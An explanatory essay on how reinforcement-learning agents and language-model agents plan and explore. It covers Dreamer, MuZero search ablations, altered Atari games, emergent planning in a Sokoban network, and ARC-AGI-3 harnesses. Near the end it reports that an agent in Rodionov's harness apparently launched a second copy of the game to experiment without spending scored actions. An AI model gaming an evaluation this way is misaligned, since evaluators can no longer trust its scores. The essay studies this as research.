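*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version of Dreamer. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer consists of a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates the future reward from each situation.

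Dreamer's world model compresses each screen into a code and keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions. From these it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues, and to rebuild the screen. Rebuilding the screen lets Dreamer learn how ladders and skulls behave before it earns a point, while MuZero's training does little to teach this. But Dreamer still can't learn that a key is worth points until it has picked one up.

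Training starts from situations in the agent's stored experience and continues them in imagination for 15 steps. The actor proposes actions and the world model predicts the results, without running the game. The training process then works backward through the imagined sequence and calculates a return for each step t:

R(t) = r + 0.997 × c × [0.05 × v + 0.95 × R(t+1)]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the model predicts that the game continues and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the critic's estimate, which replaces R at the end of the sequence. If an action led to a higher return than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to take it. A small bonus for randomness stops the actor from settling on one action too early.

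The critic estimates the value of rewards that come after these short sequences end. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 that lies 230 steps ahead is worth about 0.5. Once the critic has learned this, an imagined sequence gets credit for ending in a state that leads to the reward, although it stops long before reaching it.

This search by predicted return ends with training. During play, Hafner and colleagues choose actions "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead planning".

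Part of Dreamer's world model still runs during play. The actor's input is the model's code for the screen, together with the running memory, so at every step the deployed system has to compress the new screen and update the memory with the action it has just taken. It never uses the model to predict what would happen if it took some other action, so it has no alternatives to compare. During play, Dreamer's world model provides perception and memory, while MuZero's works as a simulator. Removing the model from Dreamer would leave the actor without its input, but that would not show that the actor had been planning.

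With sticky actions and only 200 million frames, Dreamer averaged 1,852 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall!, both well below the average human's score. The bonus for randomness may explain why it scored at all on Montezuma's Revenge. Hafner and colleagues designed the bonus to dominate while rewards are out of reach, so the actor keeps trying varied actions and may find the first key by chance. After that, the model has a reward to predict.

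### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer's best-known result is on a different exploration problem, obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. Every game generates a new world, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. It has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

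Hafner and colleagues trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each. That is 58 days of play at the stated 20 steps a second, though the paper reports about 100 days. Each run took nine days on a single graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training, without human recordings or a curriculum that made the task harder in stages. Three other learning algorithms found none. Even at the end of training, Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of games. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond.

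The researchers also changed the game's settings:

- They adopted a block-breaking rule from earlier work, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.
- They kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds, since a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
- They let the game continue after the agent broke diamond ore. The original version stopped there, often before the agent had collected the diamond.
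- They let the agent craft items through abstract commands.

The rewards also helped. In each game, the agent earns one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log through several tools to the diamond. The other algorithms averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points, so agents with no world model can obtain the early items. Each item gives Dreamer's model a new reward to predict and leaves the agent better equipped to find the next. Montezuma's Revenge gives no such points on the way to its first key.

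Dreamer's imagined sequences don't cover the whole task either. Each is fifteen steps long, which is three quarters of a second of Minecraft, and a game can last 36,000 steps. Dreamer learned the route from the first tree to the diamond over the course of training, as the critic passed value back from each milestone to the situations before it and the actor learned what to do in each situation.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game at all during training, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and its policy first imitated the players and then improved in imagination, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it. The reward model could learn about diamonds because people had already found them.

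### Switching off MuZero's search

MuZero uses search to choose moves in practice games, produce training targets and choose moves in the final test. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much each use contributes. They ran MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small version of Ms. Pacman with changeable mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control problems. They also trained versions that used the full search for only some of these purposes. Versions that did not use it for training targets produced them by looking just one step ahead.

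| Version | Full search for training targets | Search in practice games | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

On this scale, 0 percent is the score of an untrained policy and 100 percent is the score of full MuZero. Using search throughout training raised the median score by 43.6 points, and adding search at test time raised it by another 9.7. The network that scored 90.3 percent played without tree search, so most of the gain from search was already in its weights.

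Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found something similar on Atari, where a trained MuZero played well when it chose moves from its policy network alone. They suggest that the policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". Adding simulations, up to about 100 per move, improved play only slightly. In Go, performance kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training.

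The medians hide similar differences between Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. Search at test time mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but little in most of the others. Shallow search was often enough for training, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. None of their eight tasks is a standard hard-exploration game, so we can't tell from the percentages how much search would help once an agent had found its first rewards in Montezuma's Revenge.

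Another experiment tested whether search helps in unfamiliar mazes, using agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 other mazes. Planning with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they fell sharply. Planning with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than ones trained directly on the new mazes. An agent that plans during play can therefore fail in a new setting even with a perfect model, because the policy and value estimates that guide its search may not transfer.

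Another experiment points to the same weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. Breadth-first search tries actions that the policy would rarely take, where the value estimates are least reliable.

### Later work on search and world models

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that search cannot simply replace a learned policy, but attributes this mainly to how value estimates are learned rather than to errors in the model, as is usual. Search is slow, so researchers usually train these estimates on games played by a policy that does not search. A planner then reaches situations that this policy avoids, where the estimates may be too high, and favors them because of those errors. The paper's algorithm, MRS.Q, corrects for this overestimation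 and outperforms leading agents both with and without world models. So the small benefit of search at test time in Hamrick and colleagues' study may partly reflect how MuZero learns its values, and better estimates could make such search more useful.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also distinguishes having a world model from using it well. It says that decision-time planning adapts immediately to a changed goal but is exposed to the model's errors at every step. Dreamer's design doesn't give its actor this flexibility, since a new goal would require more training on imagined trajectories.

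Switching off MuZero's tree search measures only how much the agent gains from the search its designers built. It can't detect any search that the policy network learned to do internally during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that networks can learn to do this even in agents with no built-in world model.

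## Tests for planning inside trained networks

Game scores alone cannot show whether a network plans internally, but four kinds of experiment can help to find out:

1. Change the layout after training and allow no further practice. A network that works out its route during play should find a new one, while a network with fixed habits should keep heading for the old one.
2. Give the network extra computation before its first move. A search usually finds better plans when it has more time, but a stored response gains nothing from waiting.
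3. Try to read future moves from the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it while it runs. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train to predict, for example, which way the agent will push a certain box twenty moves from now.
4. Edit those activations and watch what the agent does. If a pattern stands for "push this box up", writing it into the network should make the agent push the box up. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the network carries but never uses.

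What these tests can show depends on the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, predicting a network's future moves from its activations is weak evidence of planning, because the rooms are the same every time. Once the network recognizes a room, its next fifty moves may be predictable even if it chooses each one without looking ahead. In a puzzle the network has never seen, it can't rely on recognizing the position, and a linear probe is too simple to solve the puzzle itself. If the probe still predicts distant moves, the network must already have computed much of the solution.

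### Atari games altered after training

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have run the first test on a range of Atari agents. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents software that alters a game while it runs. The games' source code is not public, so the software overwrites the console's memory. In Pong, for example, it holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task stays the same.

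Agents trained with PPO on the original games for 10 million frames had lower average scores on all nine altered versions. A small group of human players scored higher on eight of the altered versions and lower only on a version of Boxing that disabled one of their boxer's arms.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They trained agents for 200 million frames with sticky actions, using six learning algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA (a method that learns from many copies of a game at once), and tested them on 32 alterations of 17 games. For comparison, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The human tests covered 15 games, with one alteration per game, and people's scores rose on 13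 of them.

The table gives scores for six of these games, first on the original version and then on the altered one. The agents' scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
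| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

Blüml and colleagues measure each change after subtracting the score of random play, which can also differ between the two versions:

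change = [(new − random new) − (old − random old)] / |old − random old|

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 244 in the old maze and 202 in the new one. PPO's margin over random play fell 98 percent, from 6,981 to 155, while the human players' margin fell 37 percent. IMPALA held up best of the six algorithms, but even its margin fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. In Pong, the clearest case, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the paddle. When the paddle stops moving, the agent misses the ball. Standard tools that highlight the important parts of the screen do not reveal this shortcut, because they mark the ball as well as both paddles.

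A shortcut of this kind concerns which inputs the network uses, not whether it searches. The Kangaroo result needs the most care to interpret. In the original game, agents learn to punch monkeys, which Delfosse and colleagues found earns about 4.5 times as much as rescuing the baby kangaroo. Without monkeys, the agent has to climb to the baby for its points, and it may never have done so in training. In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained from the start on this safer version also scored 0. Removing the monkeys had made Kangaroo something like a hard-exploration problem, and even a planner would not know to aim for a rescue if it had never seen the reward for one.

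The altered maze in Ms. Pac-Man comes closer to a test of planning, because it changes the routes but not the rules. The new maze doesn't seem to be harder, since PPO agents trained in it scored 2,228 in the 2024 study, about the same as the 2,312 that other PPO agents scored in the original. Agents trained in the original maze scored only 456 in the new one. Delfosse and colleagues infer that these agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate.

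Trouble with reading the screen cannot fully explain the drop. Blüml and colleagues also tested six PPO agents whose inputs isolate the objects on the screen, in some cases as a plain list of positions. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but their scores fell from between 3,620 and 6,211 in the old maze to no more than 548 in the new one.

Still, a low score in a new maze is only weak evidence that a network has no internal search. MuZero has built-in search and also did poorly in unfamiliar mazes. Human players, who can plan, did worse in the new maze too. Blüml and colleagues suggest that they were tired or had come to rely on one safe path. A high score would have been more informative, but none of the six algorithms achieved one.

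### The missing tests on Montezuma's Revenge

Neither study tested an agent on an altered version of Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, and none of the tested agents was designed for hard exploration. The results therefore show how Atari agents commonly behave, but not what Go-Explore's or Agent57's networks do. The drop in performance of Salimans and Chen's agent under sticky actions does not show this either, because the rooms stayed the same.

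The HackAtari software could support a better experiment because it includes modified versions of Montezuma's Revenge, though none of Pitfall! One randomizes the starting position within the room, another shuffles the items between rooms, and a third starts the player with a full inventory.

One test for planning is to start the agent with a key already in its inventory, which is shown on the screen. The agent then has no need to fetch a key before it opens a door. A network that works out its route from what the player holds should go straight to the door, while one that follows the usual route should still climb down to the first key. Because that key is also worth points, the experimenter would have to penalize the detour, for instance with a time limit. Shuffling the items instead would be hard to interpret, because the agent sees one room at a time and even an excellent planner could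 not tell where the key had been moved.

The other three tests are also possible. Go-Explore's robustified networks have a memory, so a researcher could show one the same screen several times before letting the game continue. Probes and edits need only a copy of the trained network. However, there seems to be no published interpretability study of a Go-Explore or Agent57 network, so what their activations represent is unknown.

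### A network that solves unfamiliar puzzles

The best evidence for planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves all of its puzzles efficiently.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on a large collection of generated puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid, and set some aside for testing. Training was model-free, meaning the agent learned from rewards alone, with no simulator to look ahead in. The networks had no special structure for planning.

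Their design is called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). Its hidden state, the memory that it carries from move to move, has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates using the current screen and the numbers of nearby squares. The version that worked best, DRC(3,3), stacks three such modules and runs the stack three times for every move:

new state = f(f(f(old state, screen), screen), screen)

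Here f is one pass through the stack. The network therefore makes nine module updates before each move.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of the test puzzles. Networks with planning built into their structure did worse. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN, solved 57 percent, and I2A, which runs simulations inside the network, solved 84 percent. DRC(3,3) also learned faster than the others. After 20 million steps, it solved 80 percent of the puzzles and ATreeC solved 1 percent.

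An ordinary convolutional network solved 92 percent of new puzzles and a large ResNet, a common image-recognition design, solved 96 percent, so a high score alone does not show that a network searches. Guez and colleagues therefore looked for two further signs of planning: learning from relatively few puzzles and making good use of extra time.

### Extra time before the first move

An experimenter can give the agent extra time by making it stand still for a few steps at the start. The puzzle doesn't change, but the network keeps updating its hidden state. With six of these thinking steps, DRC(3,3) makes 63 module updates before its first free move instead of nine. Guez and colleagues report that their agent solved considerably more puzzles with these extra steps.

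*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a replication in which six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, while more than 16 made performance slightly worse. A later paper on the same design attributes the same 4.7 percent to showing the network the first screen ten times. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained only on the easiest class of puzzles. Researchers tested it on 1,000 puzzles from two harder classes, with zero to five thinking steps, and it also solved more of them when it had time to think.

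Forcing the agent to wait might help simply by giving the network time to take in the board, which could prevent a fatal push in the first few moves. The 2024 replication found a case like this, in which the agent pushed its first box about four steps too early and six thinking steps prevented the mistake. But even without forced waiting, the agent took more than six steps on average to push its first box. The researchers infer that the network uses the added time to form a more complete solution.

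They also found that the agent sometimes paces in cycles before it acts, which gives the network more steps of computation on an unchanged puzzle. Those extra steps would not help an agent that only recalled a memorized response.

The benefit of thinking time appeared mostly during the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones, possibly because further training taught the network to solve more of the medium puzzles without extra time.

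### Reading and editing the plan

Extra time could also help without any search, because the network updates each square from its neighbours and information about a distant target takes several updates to cross the board. Researchers had to look inside the network to see what those updates were doing.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to read two things from the network's activations for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's intended route. The researchers tracked how the map developed as the network computed, then edited the activations to test whether the agent relied on it. The edits changed what the agent did, so the network was using the plan to choose its moves.

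The 2024 replication similarly found, in its own network, a representation of the plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what the agent does. The plan was inaccurate at first and improved quickly as the network received more thinking steps. This connects the second test with the third, because the extra computation improves the same plan that the agent follows.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) partly explains how the weights produce the plan. A network like DRC stores its hidden state as a stack of grids called channels, each with one number per square. Some of these, the path channels, hold the plan as routes marked across the board. The weights include kernels, small filters that calculate a square's new value from the values around it. Certain kernels extend the routes from one square to the next, starting from both the boxes and the targets.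 These kernels act as part of a learned transition model, since they encode where a box or the agent ends up after a move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares the resulting process to bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. This greatly reduces the number of sequences to search. With four choices at every step, there are 4^10 sequences of ten moves, or about a million, while two searches of five moves each cover only 2 × 4^5, or 2,048.

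These findings also help explain how the network in the 2024 replication could solve puzzles larger than the 10-by-10 grids it was trained on. A rule for extending a path from one square to the next works on a board of any size, whereas a stored route would be useless on a larger board.

### Why the training conditions matter

Training rewarded the Sokoban network for solving new puzzles. The network could not store the answers to the test puzzles, and no other program searched for them, so it had to solve the puzzles itself. Go-Explore's final network, by contrast, learned from routes that a program had already found and then played the same rooms, so an internal search would have been useful but not necessary. Variety in training is also a factor in a more general argument about when mesa-optimizers are likely to appear.

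Sokoban is fairly easy to explore but hard to plan, because the agent needs a new solution each time it plays. DRC(3,3) solved most test puzzles after 20 million steps, whereas standard algorithms had made little progress on Montezuma's Revenge after billions of frames.

Irreversible moves are only part of why foresight is valuable in Sokoban, because Montezuma's Revenge has them too, such as spending a key on the wrong door. But its pyramid is fixed, so an agent can learn by trial and error which doors to leave alone and use that knowledge in every later game. Guez and colleagues also tested DRC on Boxworld, which has coloured keys that work only once and boxes that lead to dead ends. Each game has a new arrangement, so memorising what to avoid would not help. DRC solved about 80 percent of these games after 200 million steps, compared with about 50 percent for the best ResNet.

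Recurrence, the reuse of a hidden state from step to step, gives a network somewhere to build a plan. But the networks of Go-Explore and Agent57 are also recurrent, so recurrence alone doesn't distinguish the cases. The form of the memory may matter more. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a recurrent network without a board-shaped state solved 74 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, while DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent. A route is also much easier to map in Sokoban, where the player sees the whole puzzle from the start, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player sees one room and would have to remember or guess the others.

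Guez and colleagues also trained DRC on five Atari games that they considered planning-focused, and it set the best published scores on three. These games stay the same from one playthrough to the next, so the network has less need to plan in them than in Sokoban. Probing it on these games could show whether a design that learned to plan in Sokoban also plans in them.

### A plan is not yet an objective

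The Sokoban findings come from one family of networks on one kind of puzzle. DRC's board-shaped memory suits a game on a grid, and other designs may solve the same puzzles differently. The gain from extra time is modest, partly because the network already solves most puzzles without it. Performance also drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, although a search should not get worse with more time. The network may be unreliable after standing still for longer than it did in training.

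The larger gap in the evidence for mesa-optimization concerns the objective, since a mesa-optimizer needs its own objective as well as a search. Guez and colleagues do not claim that their network has one. They measured planning by behaviour, partly because it would be hard to argue from a network's inner workings that it does not plan if it had been trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The later studies do examine inner workings, but they mainly claim to show where the network stores its plan, how the plan grows, and that the plan controls the agent's moves.

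A network could do all of this without an explicit objective. Training could produce kernels that extend paths from boxes towards targets without producing anything that scores a finished plan. DRC is designed to output an estimate of future reward, which the learning algorithm uses during training, but the agent's moves come from a separate output. Finding this estimate in the activations would therefore not show that the network uses it to rank plans.

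An experiment could look for whatever makes the network prefer one complete route to another, edit it, and see how the agent's choices change. If the network has an objective of its own, the right edit should make the agent pursue a different goal just as skillfully, such as pushing the boxes efficiently onto ordinary floor squares. If the edit only makes the agent clumsy, the preference is probably built into the path-extending rules. Every training puzzle also marks its targets in the same way, so "put the boxes on the targets" and "put the boxes on squares with this marking" earn the same reward, much as seeking doors and seeking red things do in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Testing the agent on puzzles that separate the two goals would show which one it pursues.

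## Language-model agents exploring unfamiliar games

The Sokoban network learned to plan by practising on a large collection of similar puzzles. A large language model can play a game it has never practised, using only what it learned in general training, such as the fact that keys open doors. It usually plays through a harness, software that manages the model's memory, tools and turns and controls what it sees before each move. Some harnesses also carry out part of the search.

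### Go-Explore with a language model's judgement

Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, kept Go-Explore's archive of reached states but replaced its hand-written rules with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Their program repeats three steps:

1. It shows GPT-4 a numbered list of the archived states and asks for the most promising one.
2. It restores the game to that state and asks GPT-4 for a short series of actions. Each request includes the actions already tried there.
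3. It asks GPT-4 whether each new state is "interestingly new" and archives those that pass. In larger games, it archives everything first and then asks which states to remove.

They tested it on three kinds of task. In Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and follows instructions such as unlocking a red door. TextWorld consists of text adventures with goals such as finding a coin in a maze of rooms or cooking a meal.

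The baseline agents had the same number of steps. One acted at random and another asked GPT-4 only for the next action. ReAct also had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before acting, and Reflexion added a review of the previous attempt.

Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 Game of 24 problems within 150 operations, on average 70.8 percent faster than depth-first search. The other GPT-4 agents levelled off and eventually fell behind depth-first search. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, only Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin. Its GPT-4 model kept returning to rooms with unexplored exits and discarding rooms with none left, much like a breadth-first search, though nobody had programmed that order.

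Lu and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with simpler rules. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI ("put next to") | TextWorld (Cooking Game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of archived state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes above | 61 | 4 | 0 |
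| No record of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Original Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most in the two larger worlds, where agents with an archive but without the model's judgement solved almost nothing. The table has no version with GPT-4 but without the archive, though the best agents without an archive trailed the full system by 36 percent on both tasks. In Game of 24, a plain list of tried actions helped more than GPT-4's three judgements combined. So the model and the software each did part of the search.

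The original Go-Explore had only 150 steps on Game of 24 and 250 on BabyAI, whereas its Atari searches ran for two billion frames. Its low scores therefore reflect how many attempts GPT-4's judgement saves, and the older method might still succeed with more steps. The GPT-4 version produces only a successful sequence of actions, without changing any weights, and it still needs a simulator that can restore earlier states.

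### Exploring without an archive

Controlled studies from 2025 also found that language models explored poorly without outside help. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward an agent misses because it never finds the right states from the reward it misses because it makes poor use of what it has found. On the first measure, almost all the models did no better than a random baseline, except Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model did worst in mazes.

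Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested language models on bandit problems, the kind that Agent57's meta-controller solves. All the models did worse than a simple linear regression at using what they already knew. They were more useful for exploring large sets of actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible ones to try. GPT-4 did the same in Intelligent Go-Explore, picking plausible actions while the archive kept track of them.

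Those experiments used older models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and still found weaknesses in exploration. Smaller open models did better in simulated households, science experiments and crafting tasks after being trained specifically to explore. Training can therefore build part of the skill into the weights.

### Games without instructions

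ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games designed to test exploration. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to infer the rules and the goal by acting. The Foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 private, half of them in a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models.

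Players get feedback only when they complete a level. Before accepting a game, the Foundation checked that a million steps of random play did not beat any level after the first. But people can solve most of these games within minutes because they soon work out what the objects do.

The best entries in a 2025 preview contest were search programs. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a graph of the states it had seen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-placed program, which uses no learning and no language model.

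Their program divides each screen into single-coloured shapes and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It stores every distinct screen as a point in a graph, with the actions tried there and their results. If the current screen has an untried high-priority action, the program takes it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known path to a screen that has one. When no such actions remain, it moves on to the next priority level. The graph works like Go-Explore's archive, except that the program has to play its way back to a screen instead of reloading a saved state. It can retrace its path because the games are deterministic.

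In eight-hour runs, the graph search solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels in the three private games, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for an entry in which GPT-4.1 wrote code to play. It failed on levels with too many possible states, and Rudakov and colleagues expect it to fail in games with randomness or hidden information.

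The preview ranked entries by levels completed, but the full benchmark also counts actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's credit is

(h / a)²

with a cap for agents that beat the human figure. An agent that uses ten times as many actions earns 1 percent. Reasoning and tool calls between moves do not count as actions, so the formula heavily penalises searching by trial and error in the game but allows unlimited searching in thought or in code.

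### One model in two harnesses

At the launch in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. The official harness provided no tools and little guidance. Its prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The Foundation excluded custom harnesses from its official ranking because they can contain their designers' own solutions. In an early trial, researchers built a harness while looking at three public games. With that harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at 0 on a fifth.

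In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history (compaction) raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. These settings contain no advice about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair.

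ARC Prize now reports both conditions. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives these scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
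|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it did not win by trying a huge number of actions in the game.

Both harnesses run Astra on the same games, but they differ in what it can remember. ARC Prize describes neither as keeping a map of visited states, proposing moves or comparing plans. The 37-point gap between the best scores therefore measures how much Astra loses when it has to rely on its own notes, and is not evidence that the adapter does the planning the way the archive directs the search in Go-Explore. An outsider can't rule out extra machinery, however, because ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning and acknowledges that a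 model may use tools behind its provider's interface.

More reasoning effort generally helped in the Standard harness, much as thinking time helped in Sokoban, but some of the extra reasoning may have gone into rediscovering the rules. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference. The 96.7 percent score at no effort is hard to explain, since there should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting. Compaction may account for most of the score, or the setting may not switch reasoning off entirely. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

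The harness also doesn't explain all of Astra's lead over earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones.

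### Search programs that the model writes

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the real game. These programs served the same purpose as the UCT planner with the Atari emulator, but Astra had to build its own simulator from its observations. The model's weights produced the search program, and an ordinary computer ran it during play.

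In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and plan inside it. They report scores of about 99 percent with Anthropic's models and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Public-set scores are weak evidence in any case, because a harness released by the ARC Prize Foundation scores 100 percent on those games by replaying human play, much as the Brute replays its best stored sequence.

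*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests how much these three components contribute to an agent's performance. Rodionov ran four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games, playing each game once with each version. The simplest version had to keep only a written description of the game. The most elaborate had to maintain a simulator, simplify it regularly and check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly.

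In Rodionov's comparison, the simplest version scored 34.2 percent with GPT-5.4 at high effort and 72.5 percent with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. The elaborate version scored 2 to 13 points higher, depending on the model and effort. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simplest version completed every level in 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The comparison suggests that stronger models need less imposed structure, though even the simplest version could write and run short scripts.

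Rodionov also had to stop agents from using a second copy of the game as a better simulator than their own. In earlier versions of his harness, an agent could start such a copy and experiment there without spending scored actions, and one apparently did. That would have given it something close to the restorable emulator that Go-Explore uses.

### Searching during the scored game

Go-Explore's final network stores the results of the search in its weights and plays without the archive. Training fixes a language model's weights before the model plays the game, so it has to keep its discoveries in text, such as notes, retained reasoning or saved programs. Astra lost more than a third of its score when the harness kept only its notes, and without the notes it would presumably have to learn the game again.

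Some of the planning may still have happened in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games but cannot tell what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later.

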